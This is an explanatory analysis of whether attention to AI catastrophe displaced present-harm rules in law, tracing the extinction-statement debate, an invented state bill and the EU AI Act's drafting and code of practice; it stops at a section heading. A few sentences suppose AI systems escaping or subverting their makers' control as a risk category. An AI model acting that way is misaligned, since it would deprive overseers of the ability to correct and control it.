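# Did catastrophic-risk provisions replace present-harm provisions? The record in AI laws, hearings and executive orders

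## What crowding out would look like in a legal text

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes documented harm. Hiring software rejects applicants unfairly, and swindlers use cloned voices to defraud families. Many researchers also fear that the most capable models could cause severe, large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping their makers' control. Lawmakers have written rules on both kinds of harm. Since 2023, critics have argued that attention to AI catastrophe pushes present harms out of lawmaking, and others have answered that lawmakers added one set of rules to the other. Both claims are about what happened to legal texts, many of which are public, including drafts.

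### The complaint and the answer to it

The quarrel is older than 2023, but it grew much louder on 30 May of that year, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it, as had many academics.

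Critics objected within weeks. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine feeds competition between countries, which "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It said the image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists run the conversation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender accused company laboratories of publishing research that misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that October that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction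 statement, also did not want nearer problems "crowded out by a lot of speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions".

A later version of the complaint is more useful here because it includes a claim about documents. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an essay for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies turned attention to future catastrophe while politicians were working on discrimination and deepfakes. He writes that official documents never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI until a few years ago, citing the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 as examples. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in a speech, and a few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

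If Kayser-Bril means the White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, his claim is wrong as worded but nearly right in substance. The report includes a passage on machines beyond human control that could leave humanity "extinct at worst". The passage appears in a long extract in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. But the report concludes that such worries "should have little impact on current policy", a line that Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) also highlights. A search for the word "extinct" would find the passage but would not show that catastrophe had almost no bearing on what the government proposed to do.

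The same officials argued that the right near-term policies are almost identical whether or not the long-term fears are justified, so the best preparation is to work on the security, privacy and safety problems already visible. Defenders of the extinction statement later used the same reasoning. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had both helped collect signatures for the statement, made the fullest case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that present harms and extinction risk share root causes, including that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended and that competition rewards companies for skipping checks. They gave the example of a health system whose software used past spending to estimate medical need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the software gave them less care. Brauner and Chan also wrote that independent audits have already exposed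 bias in facial recognition and could one day catch a system that subverts human control. PBS reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, likewise said society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" while starting on the later ones.

Brauner and Chan conceded that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and critics focus on those differences. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, accept long-term risks as real. But they object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a near-infinite number of future people, because no present injustice can ever weigh as much as the result. The two concerns cannot grow together for anyone who reasons this way, since preventing extinction always takes priority. A simpler argument is that resources are scarce. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks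 real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers with shrinking resources spend most of their time on more urgent risks, while still trying to understand the existential ones.

Shared causes and remedies would lead legislatures to expand both catastrophic-risk and present-harm provisions, while scarce time and money would lead them to expand one and cut back the other. Both are plausible, and which one happened is an empirical question whose answer may differ between legislatures.

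### Sorting the provisions

A *present-harm provision* is a rule aimed at harm AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss, deepfakes, harm to children or unfair treatment at work. A *frontier-risk provision* is a rule aimed at severe, large-scale harm from frontier models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train them.

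In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills with present-harm provisions, covering deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed a bill with frontier-risk provisions, which would have imposed duties concerning catastrophic risk from the largest models.

Sorting rules by the harm they aim at is less simple than the common split between near-term and long-term risks, but it avoids most of the problems with those labels and with "safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) explain in *Views on AI aren't binary* that "near-term" is inaccurate because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that "long-term" is probably inaccurate because systems that escape their makers' control may do serious harm within a decade. They also have doubts about "safety", since reserving the word for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter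 for the people it affects.

Some rules are still hard to sort, especially those on cyberattacks. In a survey of 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the most common top concern, at 26.8%, was a category that combined cyberattacks with weapons. That grouping makes cyberattacks sound like a frontier risk, but *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) lists some cyber misuse among the harms already occurring, along with scams, blackmail and non-consensual imagery. It makes sense to sort these rules by who bears the duty and which harm triggers it. A longer sentence for criminals who use AI to extort money from a hospital is a present-harm provision, while a requirement that a developer test its largest model for the ability to shut down a power grid is a frontier-risk provision. Rules on manipulation divide the same way. A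 ban on chatbots that exploit lonely teenagers addresses a present harm, and a required test of whether a frontier model could sway a whole electorate addresses a frontier risk. A general duty to report serious AI incidents may fit both definitions, in which case it has to count as both.

### The test, and an invented bill

*Crowding out* happens when present-harm provisions are lost, weakened or delayed because frontier-risk provisions took their place, time or political support. The causal link is the most important part of this definition and the hardest to establish.

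To test for crowding out, an analyst compares a later text with a *baseline text* (an earlier draft, law or order) and records what the drafters added, removed, narrowed or delayed. The analyst then compares the strength of the provisions by checking whether each duty is binding, whom it covers, what the penalty is for a breach and when it takes effect. Only then is it worth looking for a cause, and the analyst should examine rival causes as closely as the suspected one. Industry lobbying, a general drive for deregulation and a change of government can each severely weaken a discrimination rule even when fears of extinction play no part.

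Suppose a state bill on automated systems has a January version and a June version. The bill and its numbers are invented.

| Subject | January version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring software | Yearly audit for employers with 50 or more staff; fine up to $50,000; starts in 6 months | Yearly audit for employers with 500 or more staff; same fine; starts in 30 months |
| Loan refusals by software | Right to an explanation; applicants may sue | Right to an explanation; only the attorney general may sue |
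| Deepfakes in election advertising | Compulsory label; fine up to $5,000 | No change |
| Job loss | Nothing | Labour department must publish a study |
| Weapons and loss of control | Nothing | Frontier developers must publish a safety plan; fine up to $1 million; starts at once |
| Dangerous failures of frontier models | Nothing | Developers must report them to a new state office |

The June version of the bill has weaker present-harm protections, even though the number of present-harm provisions has risen from three to four. Frontier-risk provisions have risen from none to two. By count, this is *addition*, in which frontier-risk provisions enter while the present-harm provisions stay or grow. But the audit rule no longer covers most employers and gives the rest two extra years, and a refused applicant can no longer go to court. The one new present-harm provision is a study that imposes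 no obligations on companies.

The present-harm side has weakened while the frontier-risk side has grown, but that alone does not show crowding out. If the sponsor had told a committee in May that the state could pay for only one enforcement team, and that she had chosen the new office for frontier models over the hiring audits, that would be crowding out by her own account. If instead an employers' association had written in February, before anyone had proposed a safety plan, to ask for the 500-staff threshold and the later date, and the June version copied its wording, lobbying would be the better explanation and the timing of the safety plan a coincidence. If a governor who took office in April had promised to veto any new burden on employers, that could also explain the change.

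The sponsor may also have given up the applicants' right to sue to win two votes for the safety plan. This would be a *trade*, in which present-harm provisions are given up, or offered, in exchange for frontier-risk provisions in the same bargain. It needs a separate name because it leaves different evidence, usually a deal that somebody can describe. More than one explanation can apply to the same bill. For example, lobbyists may have weakened the audit while a trade removed the right to sue. The cause therefore has to be examined separately for each provision.

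The answer can depend on the choice of baseline. The June version is weaker than the January version on hiring and loans, but stronger in every row than the law in force, which in this invented state has no rules on AI. Both comparisons are honest, but a writer who gives only one can pick the one that suits their conclusion. Where an earlier draft and an earlier law both exist, it is better to use both.

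### What no comparison of drafts can settle

Comparing the two versions would not reveal crowding out that happened before drafting, for example if an aide never wrote a privacy section because she was busy with safety plans. Loi and colleagues point to an influence that could work this way. A fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows a channel to people who choose which subjects get a hearing, but not whether any present-harm rule went unwritten as a result.

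Worry about catastrophe might also have helped present-harm provisions pass, for example by bringing a stalled bill to a vote when its discrimination rules would otherwise have died in committee. Nobody could tell this from the final text either, because it doesn't show what would have happened without that worry.

Indirect evidence helps somewhat. The case for crowding out is stronger if present-harm provisions shrank only in bills where frontier-risk provisions came in. If they also shrank in bills that never had a frontier-risk provision, something else can shrink them, and the case is weaker wherever that other cause was also present. A cut that came before the frontier-risk provision needs a different explanation. Statements by the drafters are valuable evidence, though politicians may give the reason that suits them.

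Counts avoid these judgements, but they give a study and a million-dollar fine equal weight. This problem is just as bad with real documents as with the invented bill. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that most of the federal documents that mention a given risk spend no more than a few sentences on it, so a tally of mentions mainly shows which risks officials thought they should name.

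### Earlier attempts to find out

The first serious attempt to check the claim was a blog post, *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023). Grunewald complained that people on both sides had asserted their view without looking at evidence, then gathered five strands of evidence, calling each weak on its own. Grunewald works in AI governance and declares a position closer to the existential-risk side.

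Only one of the five strands concerns policy. Grunewald observed that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and that members of Congress had introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Grunewald counted the British AI summit of November 2023, which focused heavily on catastrophic risk, as some evidence for the critics. This test is lenient because it would detect crowding out only if present harms had disappeared altogether. Without a baseline text, it could not show that a rule had been narrowed or delayed. It also counts introduced bills, which may never become law.

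Grunewald also built a simple statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, advocates and organisations. For ten of them, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in copyright and "AI ethics" appeared to fall a little, while interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League appeared to rise. Grunewald admits that the model leaves out likely confounders. Critics of AI companies kept gaining followers on Twitter, some of them faster than before. Their funding also held up. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Grunewald also drew a parallel with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from air pollution, but doubted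 how much it proved. All this evidence dates from roughly the first nine months of the dispute, before most legislation could have run its course. Grunewald also came to think the question of distraction was secondary, since people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to dispute about it.

Two years later, a group of philosophers assessed the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). They reconstruct it as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increasing, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians aiming their bills at future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They judge the argument largely unsupported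 but allow for some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent an extinction scenario.

Their treatment of legislation is thin, however. It rests on Biden's order and the California bills of 2024, and they rely on Grunewald for much of the rest. Newsom signed California's deepfake bills but vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, so the example is little help in judging what happens to present-harm rules when frontier-risk provisions become law. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Readers should know about this affiliation, but it is no reason to dismiss the reasoning.

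The best evidence on any part of the question comes from three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 3,000 split evenly between Britain and the United States that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated different outcomes of AI, and in the later surveys they rated separately how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

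The doomsday headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In every group of the third survey, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the second survey, though, readers of the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. The larger third survey showed no such drop, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

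These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary people forget about bias or job loss. That evidence doesn't extend to legislatures, because a committee has a fixed number of hearing days and a sponsor can call in only so many favours, while a survey participant can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

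## The EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

The European Union's AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, is a good first case because its early drafts came before the public alarm about AI catastrophe. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the elected European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators then bargained in closed meetings called trilogues, reached a deal in December 2023 and finished the wording in 2024.

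The Council of the EU's version of the Act, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If governments had already cut a protection from that text, the extinction debate of 2023 cannot explain the cut.

### Four versions of one law

The Act sorts AI mostly by use. It bans a few practices and places duties on *high-risk systems*, its term for AI used in regulated products or in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Some duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system, and others on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

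| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 4 | 4, two of them broader | 9 | 8 |
| High-risk list (Annex III) | 8 areas, 21 uses | 8 areas; drops 3 uses and adds 2 | 8 areas; adds uses in elections and on large social platforms | 8 areas, 25 uses |
| Way out of high-risk status | None | System's output is "purely accessory" to a decision | No significant risk of harm; provider must notify the authority | Provider's own assessment under four conditions; never for profiling of people |
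| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | None | None | Nearly all deployers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems |
| Transparency | Notices for chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric sorting | Adds registration by public bodies that use high-risk systems | Adds a right to an explanation of decisions | Adds machine-readable marks on AI-generated content; keeps a right to an explanation |
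| General-purpose models | None | Some high-risk requirements, through a later act | Duties for all foundation models | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most capable |

The Commission proposed banning subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people who are vulnerable through age or disability, and social scoring by public authorities. It also proposed banning, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places (the Act calls this real-time remote biometric identification). The Council extended the social-scoring ban to private companies and the exploitation ban to cover people who are vulnerable through poverty or social situation. It also widened the exceptions for police.

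Parliament removed the police exceptions and added five bans. A note from the Council of the EU's Spanish presidency dated 24 November 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), lists them: sorting people by biometric data, predictive policing, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, emotion recognition, and identifying people in recorded footage. The last ban had one exception, for prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation, according to Pingen's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (2023). CDT, a digital-rights group, says the emotion-recognition ban covered policing, border control, work and education.

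The final law keeps the full scraping ban and narrows three of the others. It bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It bans predictive policing only where software predicts someone's risk of offending from profiling or personality traits alone. The ban on biometric sorting covers sensitive traits such as race, religion and sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. Identifying people in recorded footage is now a high-risk use, which police may carry out under conditions.

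Parliament adopted its version by 499 votes to 28, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote. The vote came two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Parliament's committees had done most of the drafting before then, but members evidently weren't deterred by the new alarm from more than doubling the list of bans.

The law is stronger than the 2021 proposal in every row of the table except the one on exemptions from high-risk status. That exception is important because a provider who qualifies for an exemption avoids most of the duties on high-risk systems. The law is also weaker than Parliament's version on bans and on the assessment of rights.

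### How Chapter V works

The Commission's proposal had no rules on *general-purpose AI models*, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The Council and Parliament each added some. According to the Council of the EU note of 28 November 2023, both wanted a fairer division of responsibility along the supply chain. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model, for instance, can hardly document how that model works. Catastrophe was not the main reason for the new rules. The Council chose to adapt some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems later, whereas Parliament wrote duties for "foundation models", a common name for such models, directly into the law.

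Chapter V of the final Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they fall under the upper level.

The upper level covers models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must also test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These are the Act's frontier-risk provisions, although the legal definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights. A later code of practice settled much of what the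 term means.

A model normally enters the upper level because of the amount of computation used to train it. Under Article 51, as reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the threshold, while training it on half as much text would put it below.

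The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools as possible grounds, and says the Commission may update the threshold as the technology develops.

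These rules changed considerably during the last weeks of negotiation. A Council of the EU note of 17 October 2023 suggested red-teaming by outside testers for both the most capable models and widely used systems, meaning those with 10,000 business users or 45 million other users. By 28 November the presidency was proposing a threshold of 10^26 operations and a separate test of 10,000 business users. The law lowered the threshold to 10^25, which covers more models, but made the number of business users only one of the criteria for designation. The November draft also required evaluation of every general-purpose model, while the law requires it only for models with systemic risk. The frontier-risk side therefore gained on the threshold but lost on business users and evaluation, and the present-harm side had a similar mix of gains and losses.

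The Act's largest fines are for banned practices. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* (2023), a law firm's summary of the December deal, gives the maximum as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Under the 2024 law, the maximum for breaching Chapter V is €15 million or 3%, the same as for most breaches of the high-risk rules. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice and up to €300 million for failing to assess a frontier model.

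The bans also took effect first, six months after the Act entered into force, compared with a year for Chapter V. Most high-risk duties were due after two years, but the 2026 amendment described in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* postponed them.

The Commission's new AI Office enforces Chapter V, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The presidency described the office as an additional layer that would leave national supervision intact. In October it had suggested charging the providers of the largest models for extra staff, but lawmakers did not adopt the idea. The office and the national authorities may still compete for specialists and money, but lawmakers did not transfer the authorities' existing work on discrimination to an office for frontier models.

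### Who weakened what, and why

The exemption from high-risk status came from the Council. The Commission had treated every use in Annex III as high-risk. The Council's 2022 text excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, to avoid covering systems unlikely to cause serious violations of rights or other significant risks. BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, praised the Council's work on high-risk classification and on the definition of AI, but still feared that the Act would limit the use of AI in Europe.

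Parliament then added its own exemption, for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The presidency of the Council of the EU combined the two exemptions in a note of 25 September 2023. Systems in Annex III would be high-risk by default, but a provider could conclude otherwise after assessing its own product against three criteria. It would have to keep a record of the assessment and register the system, and authorities could make random checks. According to the note, Parliament wanted looser criteria that would give providers more freedom. This does not fit well with any account in which Parliament defended present-harm provisions and governments attacked them.

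The negotiators agreed on the mechanism on 24 October. Under the law, a system can avoid high-risk classification if it meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. A program that only converts job applications to a standard format could qualify, but one that ranks applicants by profiling them could not, because profiling always counts as high-risk.

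The Council wrote its version ten months before Ursula von der Leyen's speech on extinction, which Kayser-Bril links to the weakening of the Act. A wish to spare businesses paperwork explains the exemption far better than fear of extinction does. In the same text, the Council described many of the requirements for high-risk systems as adjusted to be "less burdensome".

The police exceptions also came from governments. The presidency wrote in November 2023 that police must be "able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work". It had earlier called predictive policing and biometric sorting important tools. *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* describes concern about the Act among police, which led some member states to argue for a separate law on police AI. A week before the final talks, 16 organisations pressed the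 Council for firm limits on AI in policing, migration control and national security (EDRi, *Civil society statement*, 2023).

The law's exceptions for police use of live facial recognition are narrower than the Commission's, but much wider than the total ban that Parliament wanted. The Commission would have let police use the technology to find suspects in any of the 32 types of crime covered by the European Arrest Warrant. The October note suggested cutting the list to 16. During the December talks the Council asked for 19, including computer crime and the trafficking of cultural goods, in a paper that the German news site netzpolitik.org published. The law lists 16. Police may also use the technology to search for certain victims and to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They normally need advance authorisation from a court or an independent authority, but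 in an emergency they may begin without it and ask within 24 hours.

The police also received other, smaller concessions. They register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Large EU databases for borders and justice have until the end of 2030 to comply. The Council also removed three police and border uses from Annex III: deepfake detection, the analysis of large data sets for crime patterns, and checks on travel documents. In October 2023 the presidency defended removing crime analytics and document checks by arguing that these uses threatened fundamental rights less than others did.

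Parliament proposed the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. Its version covered most deployers of high-risk systems and involved a six-week consultation. In November the presidency told governments that they would have to accept the duty in some form to get a deal, but proposed to make it "relatively light and easy to comply with". It wanted to confine the duty to public bodies and private firms providing services of general interest, and to replace the consultation with a notification. The law also covers deployers of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems, so Parliament regained some of the scope it had wanted. The presidency also described the duty as closely linked to the bans and the police exceptions, which looks like bargaining, but all of these provisions concern present harms.

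The Council had exempted small firms from the high-risk rules on credit scoring and on life and health insurance. In the same talks, the presidency proposed in September to drop the exemption, because an unfair refusal hurts the applicant just as much when the company is small. The final law does not include the exemption.

### The fight over foundation models

The best argument that catastrophic-risk provisions crowded out present-harm provisions comes from the last month of the talks. On 10 November 2023, France, Germany and other large member states asked for the planned rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives walked out. *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links the request to worries that the rules would cripple European start-ups such as the French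 company Mistral. Italy joined France and Germany in calling for fewer rules. With weeks left to finish the Act, negotiators had to save the chapter on foundation models, which was not in the original proposal.

The fight over foundation models may have weakened the biometric limits by using up time, or because Parliament gave ground on biometrics to save the model rules. The claim about time has some support. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the talks on foundation models the "most difficult", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. The presidency had twelve topics for the final trilogue, so a long dispute over one could easily have left less time for the others. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports in *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) that two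 issues had held up the last month of talks. But one of them was the exceptions for police and national security, which were already causing delay themselves.

The final trilogue began on 6 December and ran for three days, with breaks. The first session lasted 22 hours. By the morning of 7 December the negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose models. Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported that disagreement over law enforcement then forced a recess. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* describes negotiators spending 8 December on safeguards for police use of biometric identification. A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2023) calls live biometric identification the "most tricky point". Henning's *The Member States’ Wish List*, the netzpolitik.org article that accompanied the leaked paper, gives the same order of events.

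Biometrics therefore got a lot of time, including most of a day after the dispute over foundation models was largely over. The negotiators may have lacked energy, though. One person at the talks told Reuters after the first session, "We are exhausted. We cannot go on like that." While they rested, the Council was reportedly pressing Parliament to accept a package very close to the Council's own position on police uses. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now called the proposal "an absolute disgrace". If the night spent on foundation models tired Parliament's team more than the governments', Parliament could have given up some protections as a result, but nobody involved is on record saying so.

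The negotiators were also under time pressure, because European elections were due in June 2024 and failure in December could have delayed the Act by a year or more. Spain's presidency of the Council ended on 31 December. Henning, citing Euractiv, reports that Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, whose party governed Spain and wanted a success. Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator and also a Social Democrat, opposed them. Parliament's team was therefore divided over police powers for reasons that had little to do with frontier models.

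The evidence for a trade is weaker still. The presidency had set out its package on police uses on 17 October, more than three weeks before the walk-out. It offered governments fewer bans, and offered Parliament high-risk status for the practices that were not banned, along with possible European monitoring. ID Tech's *Compromise AI Act Would Drop Biometric Ban* (2023) reports that on 3 November the offices of Parliament's lead negotiators circulated a text that replaced the total ban on live identification with strict conditions. This was a week before the fight over foundation models broke out.

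According to *Landmark AI Deal*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, Parliament accepted military and police exemptions in return for bans such as the one on biometric sorting. The presidency's notes describe similar exchanges. For example, governments would keep an emergency procedure that lets police use systems before the usual checks, and in return the Commission would regain some control over such permissions. Both sides of these bargains concern police, security or fundamental rights. None of these accounts mentions giving up a biometric limit to save Chapter V.

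That silence is weak evidence, because the last sessions were closed and most of the reporting relies on unnamed officials. A better check is to compare the October package with the law. If Parliament had given up biometric limits to get the model rules, the law's limits should be clearly weaker than those offered in October, before the dispute.

In most places the law is no weaker than the October package. Both list 16 crimes that justify a live search for suspects. The package would have banned biometric sorting only by political opinion, religion and sexual orientation, with an exception where the trait was directly linked to a crime. The law adds race and trade-union membership and drops that exception, although police can still sort biometric data they hold lawfully. Its limit on emotion recognition matches the weaker of two options in the package. Parliament did lose on authorisation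 for live searches. The October note floated requiring a court decision, but the law also accepts a decision by an independent administrative authority, as the Commission had proposed in 2021.

The clearest loss is on national security. In October the presidency suggested either wording that would protect member states' powers over national security "in line with EU law" or more flexible language borrowed from another statute. Even the Council's paper from the December talks excluded only systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, and otherwise preserved governments' existing powers over national security. The law also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, even when a private contractor runs them. France had led the demand for a broad military and defence exemption and was among the governments opposing the rules on foundation models, so if the two disputes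 were linked, it was most likely here. But the Council had wanted national security outside the Act since 2022, before the dispute over foundation models began.

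## The EU's code of practice and the 2026 delay of high-risk rules

In 2024, the AI Act left developers of the most capable models without practical guidance on Chapter V's systemic-risk duties, and makers of high-risk systems without technical standards. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for Chapter V within a year, and during drafting they removed discrimination from the list of risks that every developer must assess. The standards for high-risk systems ran late, and in 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules by more than a year. In both cases, present-harm provisions were weakened or delayed while frontier-risk provisions stayed in place, which is the pattern that critics describe.

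### Who wrote the code

EU product law normally relies on standards bodies, whose members are mostly from industry, and presumes that a company meeting their standards complies with the law. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the former European Parliament adviser Laura Caroli for the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that this method was too slow for Chapter V, which applied a year after the Act entered into force. Lawmakers therefore asked for a code of practice to serve until standards exist.

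About 1,000 people and organisations took part. More than two-thirds of those at the opening session were academics and individual experts, and only 4% were model developers. But the developers also had their own workshops with the Commission's AI Office, where Caroli expected the most important conversations to happen. The chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups wrote the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

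The code is voluntary. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed that it was adequate, and the Commission says companies that sign can show compliance with the Act by following it. Other companies have to show compliance another way. The code's list of risks still matters to companies that never sign, because the Act has only one definition of systemic risk. The AI Office made this point in a note in the code's second draft, and suggested that the list might belong in the Office's guidelines instead.

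### Where discrimination and privacy stood in each version

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy | Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 6 | On the compulsory list | Example of a further risk that signatories may add | Open question |
| Second draft, December 2024 | 5 | On the compulsory list | Signatories must consider it | Signatories must consider them |
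| Third draft, March 2025 | 4 | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | 4 | Signatories must consider it, but may conclude that it is not systemic | Same | Same |

The six risks in the first draft were cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The drafters had not decided how to treat sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and asked the participants.

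The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five "selected" risks, because the drafters merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. They kept large-scale illegal discrimination but now excluded deliberate misuse, and gave the example of models that make high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people. A separate list of "additional risks for consideration" covered privacy, surveillance and sexual images, along with major accidents and damage to infrastructure.

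Accounts differ on which draft first divided risks into two tiers. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, date the division to the first draft, while others date it to the second. The first draft did treat risks unequally, since signatories had to assess six and could choose to add more, but two named lists first appeared in the second draft. The second draft was a gain for privacy, because signatories now had to consider a risk they could previously have ignored. Discrimination was on the compulsory list in both drafts, so the second draft did not make it optional.

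That happened in the third draft, which the chairs presented on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Only four risks remained compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to need further work. It moves discrimination, privacy, free expression and sexual images to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", along with major accidents, critical infrastructure and the stability of the financial system. The drafters evidently applied a general rule about what counts as systemic, and it removed some large-scale future harms as well as present ones.

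The move meant that developers had to define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger, only for compulsory risks. For each of these risks, they also had to name a level they would not accept. One tier might be the point at which a model gives a novice real help in growing a pathogen. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that outside assessors would check only the risks that the developer had identified. It also points out that developers were to take up an optional risk only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, which gave them a reason to ignore it.

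### Capability or reach

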